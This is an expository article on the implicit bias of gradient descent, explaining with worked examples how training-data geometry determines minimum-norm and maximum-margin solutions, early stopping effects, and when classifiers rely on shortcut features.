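# How the geometry of training data decides which fitting solution gradient descent selects

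## Why fitting the training data does not settle what a model learns

A machine learning model is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model's outputs match the labels in a set of examples. For most modern models, a great many settings of the weights match the labels perfectly. These fitting solutions (also called interpolating solutions) can differ on inputs outside the training set. Implicit bias is the tendency of a training method to arrive at some fitting solutions rather than others, even though its objective does not favor them. This bias depends on the method, the model and, to a large extent, where the training examples lie relative to one another.

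Suppose a classifier is meant to tell computer code from prose, but all the code in its training set is in Spanish and all the prose is in English. The rules "code or prose" and "Spanish or English" then give the same label to every training example but opposite labels to a passage of Spanish prose. The trainer wants the first rule, so whether a text is code is the intended feature. The text's language is a shortcut feature, a property that correlates with the label in the training data but not in general. A language model fine-tuned (trained further) on such data classified texts by language, according to *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*.

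Testing on held-out examples from the same collection does not expose the problem, because both rules score perfectly on those too. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training pipeline "underspecified" if it can produce many different models with equivalent held-out performance. It argues that a pipeline sensitive only to that performance returns an arbitrary one of these models. The choice is arbitrary with respect to the trainer's purposes, but an optimizer is a definite procedure, and for simple models one can calculate which solution it reaches. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, describe the situation as a textbook case of what philosophers of science call underdetermination, in which several hypotheses fit all the data but disagree about unseen cases, and the learning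 algorithm has to choose among them.

Neural networks appear flexible enough to express solutions that fit the training data but fail on new inputs. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reports training an image network with about 1.65 million weights on CIFAR10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, after replacing the labels with random ones. The network still fitted 100% of the training labels, but scored 9.78% on test images, which is chance level. With the true labels and the same settings, it also fitted 100% of the training labels and scored 85.75% on test images. The paper also proves that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n inputs of d coordinates each. A large enough network can therefore fit the original training set together with new inputs that have wrong labels. This means that many fitting solutions fail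 on new inputs, yet ordinary training somehow misses most of them.

### Separability, margins and hulls

The selection is easiest to see in linear models, which have one weight per input coordinate. For weights w = (w₁, w₂) and input x = (x₁, x₂), the output is the inner product w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Classification uses only the sign of the output, with positive meaning label +1 and negative meaning −1. Some versions add a constant, called the offset, before taking the sign.

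A small training set has three examples: A = (3, 1) and B = (1, 3) with label +1, and C = (−4, −4) with label −1. Multiplying each input by its label gives the signed example z, which leaves A and B unchanged and turns C into (4, 4). A linear model with weights w and no offset classifies an example correctly exactly when w·z is positive. The weights (1, 0) fit the data because they give 3, 1 and 4 on the three signed examples. The data are therefore linearly separable, meaning that some linear model classifies them all correctly. The weights (1, 1) also fit, giving 4, 4 and 8.

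These two classifiers have different margins. The margin is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example, on the correct side, and equals the smallest w·z divided by the length of w. For (1, 0) the margin is 1, since B lies one unit from the boundary. For (1, 1) it is 4/√2, or about 2.83, the largest of any direction, so (1, 1) is the maximum margin classifier, also known as the hard-margin support vector machine. A and B lie exactly at the margin and together determine the classifier, so they are its support vectors. C lies twice as far from the boundary, and moving it to (−10, −10) would not change the classifier.

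Separable data has only one maximum margin direction. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) give a short proof in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*. If two different weight vectors of length 1 shared the largest margin, their average would be shorter than 1 but would keep w·z at least as large as that margin for every example. Scaling the average up to length 1 would give a larger margin, which contradicts the assumption that the original margin was the largest.

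The convex hull of a group of points is the set of all their weighted averages. For A and B it is the line segment between them, and for three points in general position it is a filled triangle. A linear model with an offset can separate two classes exactly when their hulls do not meet. For example, if C moved to (2, 2) and kept its label of −1, it would be the midpoint of A and B, so a linear model's output there would be the average of its outputs at A and B. If those were both positive, the output at C would be positive too, so no choice of weights could fit all three points. A model without an offset can separate the classes exactly when the hull of the signed examples does not contain the origin. With C in its original position, that hull is the triangle with corners (3, 1), (1, 3) and (4, 4). Its nearest point to the origin is (2, 2), which lies in the maximum margin direction. The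 distance to that point, 2.83, equals the margin.

### Two losses and one procedure

Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. Regression, where the targets are numbers, commonly uses the squared loss, (w·x − y)², which is zero when the output w·x equals the target y. Classification commonly uses the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−w·z)), which shrinks as w·z grows but never reaches zero. It is 0.69 when w·z is 0, 0.13 when it is 2, and 0.007 when it is 5.

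Gradient descent lowers the total loss in steps. At each step, it computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way by the gradient times a small number called the step size. Stochastic gradient descent, the variant commonly used in practice, computes each step from a few examples instead of all of them.

With the squared loss, the weights can converge to a point where the loss is zero. The logistic loss has no minimum on separable data, because doubling the weights of any classifier that fits the data lowers the loss further. The weights therefore grow without bound, and only their direction can converge. In *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) study the limit point for losses like the squared loss and the limit direction for losses like the logistic loss. For plain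 gradient descent on the logistic loss, that direction maximizes the margin.

### The smallest fitting solution

A linear model trained with squared loss on one example, the input (2, 1) with target 5, has a whole line of solutions, because any weights with 2w₁ + w₂ = 5 fit the example.

Gradient descent starts at (0, 0) with step size 0.1 and minimizes half the squared loss, which avoids a factor of 2 in the gradient. The gradient is the error, w·x − y, times the input. The initial error is −5, so the first step adds 0.5 × (2, 1), which moves the weights to (1, 0.5) and the output to 2.5. The second step takes the weights to (1.5, 0.75) and the third to (1.75, 0.875). Each step halves the error, and the weights approach (2, 1). They must stay on the line through the origin and (2, 1) because every step is a multiple of the input.

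Other points on the solution line fit just as well and behave quite differently elsewhere:

| Weights | Length | Output on (2, 1) | Output on (0, 1) | Output on (1, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2.24 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| (2.5, 0) | 2.5 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| (0, 5) | 5 | 5 | 5 | −10 |

The solution that training reaches is also the shortest one that fits the data, however many examples there are. Each example contributes its error times its input to the gradient, so weights that start at zero always remain a combination of the training inputs. The set of all such combinations is the span of the data. Let w be the fitting solution in the span, and let w + v be any other fitting solution. Both give the same outputs on the training set, so v has inner product zero with every training input, and therefore with w, which is a combination of those inputs. By Pythagoras, the squared length of w +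 v is the squared length of w plus that of v. So w is the shortest fitting solution, and the only one in the span. In the example, (0, 5) is (2, 1) plus (−2, 4), and the squared lengths are 25 = 5 + 20.

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* brought this argument into the discussion of neural networks. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) also gives it, and notes that it requires the loss to be zero when the labels are fitted, which is true of the squared loss but not the logistic loss. The argument also requires the weights to stay in the span of the inputs, and they do under both losses because the gradients are linear combinations of the inputs.

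Starting somewhere other than zero changes the outcome. From (−2, 4), the initial output on (2, 1) is again 0, so the steps are the same as before and training ends at (0, 5). Gunasekar and colleagues state the general result that gradient descent reaches the fitting solution closest to its starting point. Neither the step size nor the number of examples per step affects which solution this is. Adding momentum (carrying over part of the previous step) doesn't affect it either, if training starts from zero. All this assumes that training reaches a fit, but in the example a step size above 0.4 makes the error grow at every step. For this reason, Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, treats whether training reaches a fit and which fit it reaches as logically distinct questions, and states the smallest-norm result ("norm" is the technical word for length) on the condition that the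 weights converge to a fitting solution.

A toy version of the code classifier shows how such a rule can favor a shortcut. Each text has two features: +1 for code or −1 for prose, and +2 for Spanish or −2 for English. The training set contains Spanish code, (1, 2) with target +1, and English prose, (−1, −2) with target −1. Both examples give the same equation, w₁ + 2w₂ = 1. Its smallest solution, which Zhao also works out, is (0.2, 0.4). On English code, (1, −2), the output is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the text is misclassified as prose. The weights (1, 0) also fit the training data and classify this text correctly. The smallest solution gives language more weight only because that feature has larger values. With ±1 for both features, the smallest solution is (0.5, 0.5) and the output on English code is exactly zero, a tie.

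So the smallest solution need not be the one the trainer wants, and researchers dispute how often it is a good one in practice. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, holds that standard bounds for small-norm predictors can explain why linear regression generalizes. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply to such arguments that no theorem links the simplicity of an individual model, small norm included, to good performance on new data, and that calling a model simple involves an unstated assumption about the world. In the 2016 paper on random labels, a solution with a larger norm had a lower test error. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the smallest-norm solution had norm 220 and a test error of 1.2%. After the images were preprocessed with a wavelet transform, the norm rose to 390 and the error fell to 0.6%. Because the two solutions use different descriptions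 of the images, this comparison does not refute a preference for small norm within one description. It does suggest that the description matters more than the norm, as it did in the toy classifier.

### Conditions one can check on the data

A data-side condition is a checkable property of the dataset that, for a fixed model and optimizer, implies which solution training reaches. For linear regression with weights that start at zero, it is enough that no training input is a linear combination of the others. A fitting solution then exists for any targets, and we can compute the one gradient descent will find by solving a system of n equations instead of training. Wu and colleagues point out that the same property guarantees separability in classification, since we can solve for weights that output each example's label exactly.

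Such conditions are harder to find for neural networks. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, study very small networks of ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. One of their conditions requires the training inputs to be nearly at right angles to each other. That is, the squared length of the shortest input must exceed the largest inner product between two different inputs by a factor that grows with the number of examples. Under that condition, gradient descent ends close to the smallest-norm solution, though not exactly at it. For unrestricted data, earlier work had found a counterexample with three examples. The required factor also contains a constant that the theorem only requires to be "sufficiently large", so the condition can be checked more in principle than in practice.

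The definition specifies "given a fixed model and optimizer" because the solution depends on these as well as on the data. Zhao shows that if each weight is written as the square of a trainable number and training starts very near zero, the equation w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 leads to (0, 0.5) instead of (0.2, 0.4). In the toy classifier, that would mean ignoring code altogether. For a pretrained language model, the starting weights must also be held fixed. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes fine-tuning successive snapshots of a model, saved during its pretraining, on the same examples of insecure computer code. Some snapshots became measurably more likely to give misaligned answers in general and others slightly less likely, so no property of the fine-tuning data alone could have predicted both results.

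### The limit and the stopping point

Most exact results describe the limit of infinite training, but real training stops after finitely many steps. The difference hardly matters in the regression example, where ten steps reduce the error from 5 to about 0.005. It can matter a great deal with the logistic loss. Vardi reports that the distance between the direction of the weights and the maximum margin direction generally shrinks only like 1/log T, where T is the number of steps, so halving the distance requires squaring T.

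Training indefinitely is not always better than stopping early. Wu and colleagues analyze logistic regression with noisy labels and at least as many dimensions as examples, so the training data are separable although the population is not. With a well-chosen stopping time, the logistic loss on new data approaches the best achievable value as the training set grows. In the limit of endless training, that loss is infinite, because the weights grow without bound and some new examples always fall on the wrong side. The difference is smaller for the misclassification rate, but for a broad class of problems, every solution that fits the training data needs exponentially many examples to get close to the best rate, while the early-stopped model needs polynomially many.

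Buna, Liu and Rebeschini (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification*, find the same pattern for two overlapping clouds of points with some of the labels flipped. In their simulation with 972 examples, 3,888 dimensions and 10% flipped labels, the error on new data first falls and then rises as gradient descent nears a fitting solution. They also prove that, in one setting, going from a thousand examples to a million cuts the early-stopped model's excess error (its error beyond the unavoidable minimum) by a factor of about 100. If the number of dimensions grows slightly faster than the number of examples, the lower bound they prove for linear fitting solutions only halves. In both papers the stopping time depends on the true weights, which are unknown in practice, so the results show how good some point on the path is but not how to find it.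 The harm from continuing to a fitting solution also comes from fitting noise, so stopping early need not help with a shortcut that agrees with every label.

Training can reach a tiny loss and still be far from its limit. Vardi discusses certain multi-layer linear networks in which training forever leads to the same kind of solution from any starting weights that reach a small loss. But if training stops at a fixed loss, even one as low as 10⁻¹⁰, and the starting weights were large relative to that target, the solution minimizes a different measure of size.

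## Separable data lead to the maximum margin classifier

With the squared loss, the solution that gradient descent reaches depends on where it starts. With the logistic loss on separable data, the starting point has no effect on the limit, and the training examples alone fix the final direction of the weights. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved this for linear models without an offset, under three assumptions:

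- The data are linearly separable, so some weight vector has a positive inner product with every signed example.
- The loss is smooth and decreases toward zero, and its slope shrinks exponentially as the output w·z grows. The logistic loss meets this condition.
- The step size is constant and small enough. For the logistic loss summed over the examples, it must be below 8 divided by the largest eigenvalue of the matrix Σzzᵀ, which one can compute from the data before training.

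The weights after t steps are then

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest vector with ŵ·z ≥ 1 for every signed example z. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset, and in the exceptional cases it grows no faster than log log t. The first term therefore dominates, and the direction of the weights converges to that of ŵ. This is the maximum margin direction: a vector whose smallest output is 1 has a margin of 1 divided by its length, so the shortest such vector has the largest margin.

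### Why the nearest examples decide the direction

As the weights w grow, the output w·z on every signed training example z also grows without bound. Each gradient descent step adds a multiple of every z to the weights. For the logistic loss, that multiple is the step size times 1/(1 + e^(w·z)), which is always positive. If a vector u separates the data, every u·z is also positive, so the step has a positive inner product with u and cannot be zero. But gradient descent with a small enough step size on a smooth loss drives the gradient to zero. This can happen here only if every coefficient 1/(1 + e^(w·z)) approaches zero, which means every w·z grows without bound.

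Once the outputs are large, an example's coefficient is almost exactly e^(−w·z), so a small difference between two outputs produces a large ratio between their coefficients. The training set in the previous section had the signed examples A = (3, 1), B = (1, 3) and C = (4, 4). At weights (1, 1), the outputs are 4, 4 and 8, and C's coefficient is about 2% of A's. At weights (3, 3), the outputs are 12, 12 and 24, and C's coefficient is about six millionths of A's. From then on, almost all of the change in the weights comes from A and B.

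The pulls of A and B also balance each other. If the weights turn toward A, the output on B becomes smaller than the output on A, and B's pull becomes exponentially larger than A's, which turns the weights back. So in the limit, the weights are a combination Σαz of signed examples, where no α is negative and only the examples with the smallest output have a positive α.

These two properties are enough to identify ŵ. If we scale ŵ so that its smallest output is 1, then any other vector u with u·z ≥ 1 for every example satisfies u·ŵ = Σα(u·z) ≥ Σα. Because each example with a positive α has output exactly 1, Σα also equals Σα(ŵ·z) = ŵ·ŵ. Therefore u·ŵ ≥ ŵ·ŵ, so u cannot be shorter than ŵ. This sketch assumes that the direction of the weights converges, and most of the full proof is devoted to showing that it does.

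The weight grows logarithmically because the steps shrink. With a single signed example z = 1, each step adds roughly e^(−w) to the weight w. If w is log t after t steps, the next step adds about 1/t, which is also the rate at which log t grows. The loss at that weight is about 1/t.

### The shortest vector in the convex hull

As with the triangle in the previous section, training converges to the direction of the point nearest the origin in the convex hull of the signed examples, which is the shortest vector in the hull. Gong and Li (2026), in *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, write each gradient step as a positive number times a weighted average of the signed examples. Each step therefore points in the direction of some point in the hull, and so do the weights if they start at zero. Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Risk and parameter convergence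 of logistic regression*, show that the largest possible margin equals the length of this shortest vector.

To see why, let p be the shortest vector in the hull. For any direction u of length 1, the smallest u·z over the signed examples z is at most u·p, since p is a weighted average of those examples, and u·p is at most the length of p. So no direction has a margin larger than the length of p. The direction of p achieves this margin because every signed example satisfies p·z ≥ p·p. If some example did not, moving slightly from p toward it would give a shorter vector still in the hull.

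If the signed examples are (2, 0) and (1, 2), their hull is the line segment between them. With weight a on the first and 1 − a on the second, the average is (1 + a, 2 − 2a), and its squared length is 5 − 6a + 5a². This is smallest at a = 0.6, so the shortest vector is 0.6 × (2, 0) + 0.4 × (1, 2) = (1.6, 0.8). Its inner product with each example is 3.2, which is also its squared length, so the margin is √3.2, or about 1.79. Gradient descent ends up giving the first coordinate twice the weight of the second.

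The condition p·z ≥ p·p also tells us which new examples would matter. The signed example (3, 1) has inner product 5.6 with (1.6, 0.8). That exceeds 3.2, so adding the example enlarges the hull but leaves its shortest vector where it was. The example (1, 0) has inner product 1.6 and does change the result:

| Signed examples | Shortest vector in the hull | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), (1, 2) | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.79 |
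| the same, with (3, 1) added | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.79 |
| the same as the first row, with (2, 0) repeated ten times | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.79 |
| (2, 0), (1, 2), (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |

In the last row, a single extra example removes the second coordinate from the limiting classifier. This dataset is also one of the exceptional ones, because the example (1, 2) lies exactly at the margin but has zero weight in the average. The example still makes the classifier's second weight grow, but only like half of log log t, while the first grows like log t.

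Repeating a point cannot change the limiting direction because it does not change the convex hull. Ten copies of (2, 0) contribute ten times as much to the gradient as one, but each contribution shrinks exponentially with the output, so raising the output on that point by ln 10, about 2.3, cancels the factor of ten. This fixed amount becomes negligible as the outputs grow. The copies do matter early in training, because the first step from zero points along the unweighted average of all the examples, copies included.

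The usual way to add an offset to the model is to give every input an extra coordinate equal to 1 and treat the offset as another weight. The theorem still applies, but as Soudry and colleagues point out, the weights converge to the maximum margin direction in the enlarged space, which can give a different classifier from the standard support vector machine. Suppose the inputs are single numbers, with 1 labeled +1 and −10 labeled −1. The standard support vector machine places the boundary halfway between them, at −4.5. In the enlarged space, the signed examples are (1, 1) and (10, −1), and the shortest vector in their hull is (1, 1). The classifier is therefore the sign of x + 1, with its boundary at −1, much closer to the positive example.

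### How fast the direction converges

For almost every dataset, the training loss falls like 1/t, while the direction approaches its limit only at the rate 1/log t. Soudry and colleagues show that the margin approaches its maximum at the same rate. They also show that when the support vectors span the data, the remainder ρ(t) converges to a fixed, computable vector. For the examples (2, 0) and (1, 2) with step size 1, this gives weights close to (0.5, 0.25) log t + (0.84, 0.62). After a million steps, the loss is about 3 × 10⁻⁷, but the direction is still about 1.2 degrees from its limit. After a trillion steps, the loss is about 3 × 10⁻¹³ and the angle is about 0.6 degrees.

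A classifier can therefore keep changing long after its training loss has become small. In the same paper, a convolutional network trained on CIFAR10 images had a training loss of 0.1 after 50 passes through the data and 0.00003 after 4,000. Meanwhile, its validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but its validation loss more than doubled, from 0.52 to 1.18. The theorem does not cover this network, but it predicts the same pattern for linear models, where the loss on any validation example that the maximum margin classifier gets wrong grows like log t. Soudry and colleagues recommend using validation error instead of validation loss to decide when to stop training.

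Convergence is slow because the step size stays constant while the gradient shrinks toward zero. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2019) proves that, with a constant step size, no loss in a broad family gives a faster rate than 1/log t, and that losses with exponential tails, such as the logistic loss, achieve this rate. The margin approaches its maximum faster, at the rate log t/√t, if one divides the gradient of the exponential loss e^(−w·z) by the current total loss and uses a step size of 1/√(t + 1). *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026) lists later improvements to 1/t for such normalized steps and log t/t² for accelerated methods. All of these methods reach the same classifier sooner, while some other optimizers select a different one.

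It is less clear whether faster margin maximization helps in practice. Nacson and colleagues trained a 28-layer network on CIFAR10, computing each step from the whole training set, and got a test error of 6.93% with normalized steps and 9.90% with ordinary ones. Stochastic gradient descent with momentum and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) did better than both, at 4.45%. Vardi also cites a proof by Shamir that a linear model has a large margin on most of its training examples well before its direction is close to the limit, and that this is enough for good generalization. Slow convergence therefore does not mean that a model stopped earlier must overfit.

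Larger constant step sizes reduce the loss faster. For inputs of length at most 1 and a loss averaged over the examples, step sizes below 8 guarantee that the loss decreases at every step. Above that, the loss may oscillate at first. Gong and Li prove that for a small enough target loss ε, a step size of 1/ε reaches the target in a number of steps that grows only as a power of ln(1/ε), whereas small step sizes need roughly 1/ε steps. The power depends on the margin and on how many dimensions the signed examples span. If the margin is at least 1/√2, the loss does not oscillate at any step size. Every signed example then lies within 45 degrees of the maximum margin direction, so any two are within 90 degrees of each other, and a step that raises the output on one cannot lower the output on another.

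### When no linear model fits all the labels

Everything so far requires separable data. Suppose the training set contains the input x = 1 ten times, nine times with label +1 and once with label −1. The signed examples are nine copies of 1 and one copy of −1, so their hull contains the origin. The total loss is 9 log(1 + e^(−w)) + log(1 + e^w), and its slope is zero when e^w = 9. Gradient descent therefore converges to the finite weight ln 9, or about 2.2, at which the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to the label +1.

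The number of copies now determines the weight. With ninety-nine positive labels and one negative, the weight would be ln 99, or about 4.6. If we removed the negative label, the weight would grow without bound, however many positive labels there were. Copies cause a logarithmic shift in both settings, but the shift remains visible only in the non-separable one, because the outputs stay finite.

Ji and Telgarsky show that every dataset, separable or not, divides in exactly one way into a separable part and a remainder, either of which may be empty. An example belongs to the separable part if some weight vector gives it a positive output without giving any other example a negative one. In the remainder, any weight vector that classifies one example correctly misclassifies another. Equivalently, some weighted average of the remainder's signed examples, with a positive weight on each, is zero.

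Within the space that the remainder spans, gradient descent's weights converge to the finite point that minimizes the remainder's loss. Orthogonal to that space, they grow without bound in the maximum margin direction of the separable part, computed after removing each separable example's component in the remainder's space. Ji and Telgarsky prove that the path approaches a ray with a finite starting point for the logistic loss with weights that start at zero. The finite part converges much faster than the direction. These results hold for suitably small steps. Gong and Li note earlier findings that gradient descent with large steps on non-separable data can fall into a cycle and never reach the minimum.

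For example, suppose a dataset contains the input (1, 0) ten times, nine with label +1 and one with label −1, and the input (3, 1) once with label +1. The weight vector (0, 1) gives (3, 1) a positive output and the other examples zero, so (3, 1) is the separable part. The first weight converges to ln 9, as before, and the second grows like log t. The 3 in (3, 1) does not affect either limit, because it lies along the coordinate on which the other examples conflict.

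In the limit, the first coordinate does not affect how this classifier labels any input whose second coordinate is nonzero, but the model can take a very long time to label a given input this way. For the input (5, −0.1), the first coordinate contributes 5 ln 9, or about 11, to the output. The second weight would have to exceed 110 to outweigh this, and because it grows logarithmically, that takes more than 10⁴⁷ steps. Until then the model labels the input +1, while the limiting classifier labels it −1.

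### High dimensions, where every example is a support vector

The maximum margin classifier is the shortest w with w·z ≥ 1 for every signed example z. The smallest fitting solution from the squared loss, often called the minimum-norm interpolant, is the shortest w with w·z = 1 for every z. They are the same vector exactly when every example lies at the margin. In low dimensions the maximum margin classifier usually depends on a few examples, but in high enough dimensions all of them can lie at the margin and determine it.

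*On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions* (Hsu, Muthukumar and Xu, 2020) gives a test for this that requires no training. If no signed example is a linear combination of the others, solving n equations gives the smallest fitting solution, as before, and this solution equals Σαz for exactly one set of coefficients α. All the examples are support vectors if and only if every α is positive. *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features* (Ardeshir, Sanford and Hsu, 2021) describes the same condition geometrically. The hull of the signed examples extends to a flat surface, as a triangle extends to a plane. The two solutions coincide when the point of that surface nearest the origin lies inside the hull.

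The three signed examples (2, 0), (1, 2) and (3, 1) fail the test's requirement, because three vectors in two dimensions are always linearly dependent. We can give each example an extra coordinate of its own, equal to c for that example and 0 for the others. This coordinate is a memorization feature, a property unique to one training example that lets a model fit it without learning anything general. With c = 1, the α for (3, 1) is negative, so that example is still not a support vector. Once c exceeds about 2.15, all three α values are positive and every example is a support vector.

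Random data in high dimensions behave much like this, since each example has a large component that it shares with no other. Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues proved the first result of this kind in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* (2020). Suppose that the coordinates of n inputs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution and the labels are fixed in advance. If the number of dimensions d exceeds 10n ln n + n − 1, every example is a support vector with probability at least 1 − 2/n. Ardeshir and colleagues later found the exact threshold, 2n ln n. As n grows, the probability that every example is a support vector tends to one above this threshold and to zero below it. In their simulations, the change happened near the same threshold for six distributions.

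A rough calculation explains the threshold. The squared length of each input is about d, while the inner products between different inputs are only of order √d. An example stops being a support vector when the other examples alone push its output above 1. Their combined push is approximately a random number with mean zero and standard deviation √(n/d), and the largest of n such numbers is about √(2 ln n) standard deviations. This maximum stays below 1 when d is greater than 2n ln n, or about 13,800 dimensions for 1,000 examples. Separability alone requires far fewer dimensions, because by a theorem of Cover, random data with fixed labels are very likely to be separable once d is somewhat above n/2, which is 500 here.

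Real features rarely have equal variance, so the raw number of dimensions can be misleading. Hsu and colleagues replace it with two effective dimensions. The first is the sum of the variances divided by the largest variance, and it must be much greater than n log n. The second is the square of the sum of the variances divided by the sum of their squares, and it must be much greater than n. In their example with 32 training points and more than 32,000 wave-shaped features, all 32 points were support vectors when the effective dimensions were about 22 and 108. Only 18 were support vectors when a few features had most of the variance and the effective dimensions were about 2 and 3.

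Above the threshold, the logistic and squared losses lead to the same classifier, provided the squared-loss run starts from zero. Muthukumar and colleagues use this to study how well the maximum margin classifier generalizes, since the smallest fitting solution is easier to analyze. Classical guarantees don't help here, because they give a low error bound only when few examples are support vectors or the margin is large relative to the inputs. In one of their models, n examples have n² features, of which about √n have larger variance than the rest, and the true rule uses only those. These high-variance features account for a share n^(−q) of the total variance. For q between 0.5 and 1, Hsu and colleagues' conditions imply that every example is a support vector, yet the classification error still tends to zero as n grows. Predicting the underlying numerical value fails in the same range. If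 all features have equal variance, classification fails as well.

In high dimensions, the number of examples that share a feature also matters again. Exact copies of an example leave the hull unchanged, but different examples that share a feature change it, because averaging them shrinks their individual components and keeps the shared one. For example, if (2, 0) and (1, 2) from before each have their own memorization feature of size 3, the maximum margin classifier's weight on the second shared coordinate is 0.63 times its weight on the first. If we replace (2, 0) with ten examples that have the same shared coordinates but separate memorization features, the ratio falls to 0.22, while ten exact copies would leave it at 0.63.

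## When the maximum margin classifier relies on a shortcut

In small examples, we can read the weight that the maximum margin classifier gives to a shortcut directly from the shortest vector in the hull. Suppose the code classifier has no offset. Its intended feature is +a for code and −a for prose, and its shortcut is +b for Spanish and −b for English, where a and b set the features' scales.

### One dataset in three versions

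Suppose first that, as before, all the code is in Spanish and all the prose is in English. Both kinds of text give the signed example (a, b), so the hull is this single point and the maximum margin classifier has weights proportional to (a, b). On English code, (a, −b), its output is proportional to a² − b², so its prediction follows the feature with the larger scale. With the earlier scales, a = 1 and b = 2, that feature is the shortcut, and the classifier labels English code as prose, as it did with the squared loss.

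Adding counterexamples, which are texts on which the shortcut points to the wrong label, reduces the shortcut's weight to zero. English code and Spanish prose both give the signed example (a, −b), so the hull becomes the line segment from (a, b) to (a, −b). Its nearest point to the origin is (a, 0), however large b is. One counterexample among a million texts is enough, because repeating a point does not change the hull. With a = 1 and b = 2, the margin drops from 2.24 to 1.

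In this second version, a counterexample differs from the other texts only in its language. Real examples also have peculiarities, such as an unusual variable name. In the third version, a = 1 and each of q counterexamples has its own memorization feature of scale N. The signed counterexamples are (1, −b, N, 0, …), (1, −b, 0, N, …) and so on. We assume that the majority examples, on which the two features agree, have no memorization features, so they all remain at (1, b, 0, 0, …).

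By symmetry, the shortest vector in the hull gives every counterexample the same weight. If t is their total weight, the majority point has weight 1 − t, and the average has three kinds of coordinate:

- the intended coordinate is 1, since it is 1 for every signed example
- the shortcut coordinate is b(1 − t) − bt = b(1 − 2t)
- each memorization coordinate is Nt/q

The squared length, 1 + b²(1 − 2t)² + N²t²/q, is smallest at t = 2b²/(4b² + N²/q). At this value of t, the shortcut's weight is bN²/(4qb² + N²) and the intended feature's weight is 1.

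A fresh counterexample, one that was not in the training set, has a memorization feature of its own, to which the classifier gives zero weight. Its output is 1 − b²N²/(4qb² + N²). This is negative, so that the classifier gets the example wrong, exactly when

4q/N² + 1/b² < 1.

With b = 2 and N = 4, the left side is (q + 1)/4. One or two counterexamples are too few, three produce a tie, and four suffice:

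| Counterexamples (q) | Weight on the shortcut | Weight on each memorization feature | Margin | Output on a fresh counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.73 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.53 | −0.33 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.41 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.34 | 0.2 |

For q = 1, the weights are (1, 1, 1). The signed training examples (1, 2, 0) and (1, −2, 4) both have output 3, so the classifier fits them with a margin of 3/√3, or 1.73. On the counterexample, the shortcut contributes −2 and the memorization feature offsets this with +4. The weights (1, 0, 0), which use only the intended feature, also fit the data, but their margin is only 1. The maximum margin classifier therefore combines the shortcut with memorization, even though it could fit the data without memorizing.

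The term 1/b² comes from the first version, where a = 1 and the classifier can rely on the shortcut only if b exceeds 1. The term 4q/N² measures the influence of the counterexamples. It grows without bound as N shrinks to zero, which gives the second version. As N grows, the term vanishes and the counterexamples stop having any effect. Since 1/b² is positive, N²/4 counterexamples are always enough to prevent reliance on the shortcut, however strong it is. The number of majority examples is absent from the formula only because they are assumed to have no memorization features.

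### Geometric skew

The four kinds of text in the second version of the example resemble a standard case of shortcut learning, in which most cows appear on grass, most camels appear on sand, and a few of each appear on the other background. Yet the maximum margin classifier ignores the shortcut. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) start from this observation in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* and ask why classifiers trained on real images use backgrounds even when the shape of the object determines the label.

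Earlier explanations relied on the intended feature being noisy or harder to learn than the shortcut. To rule out both possibilities, Nagarajan and colleagues define a class of easy tasks in which the intended features determine the label perfectly and have the same distribution in training and testing. The shortcut is a separate coordinate that takes two values and is independent of the intended features within each class.

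Nagarajan and colleagues' explanation depends on how the intended features are spread over many coordinates. On real images, the shortest weights that use only those coordinates and classify every example with a margin of at least 1 get longer as the number of examples grows. When counterexamples are rare, the shortest such weights for the counterexamples alone, w_min, are therefore much shorter than those for the whole training set, w_all. A classifier can then fit the majority with the shortcut and the counterexamples with weights close to w_min, for a smaller total length than w_all. They call the gap in length between w_min and w_all a geometric skew.

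The toy example has the same kind of gap, but only its counterexamples have memorization features, so it is not one of their easy tasks. With b = 2 and N = 4, fitting the whole dataset without the shortcut takes weights of length 1. Fitting one counterexample takes weights of length 0.24, and fitting four takes 0.45.

Their theorem bounds the shortcut's weight w_sp in terms of the ratio k, the length of w_min divided by the length of w_all. For an easy task whose shortcut takes the values +1 and −1, the maximum margin classifier, scaled so that its smallest output is 1, satisfies

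1 − 2√k ≤ w_sp ≤ 1/k − 1.

If k is 0.01, the shortcut's weight is at least 0.8. Reversing the shortcut then lowers an output by at least 1.6, which is enough to misclassify any majority example at the margin. If k is 0.95, the weight is at most about 0.05. The bounds are loose in between. At k = 0.5, the lower bound is negative and the upper bound is 1. These simplified bounds also omit the full theorem's correction terms, which are small only if the shortcut's scale is large compared with the margin that the intended features provide alone.

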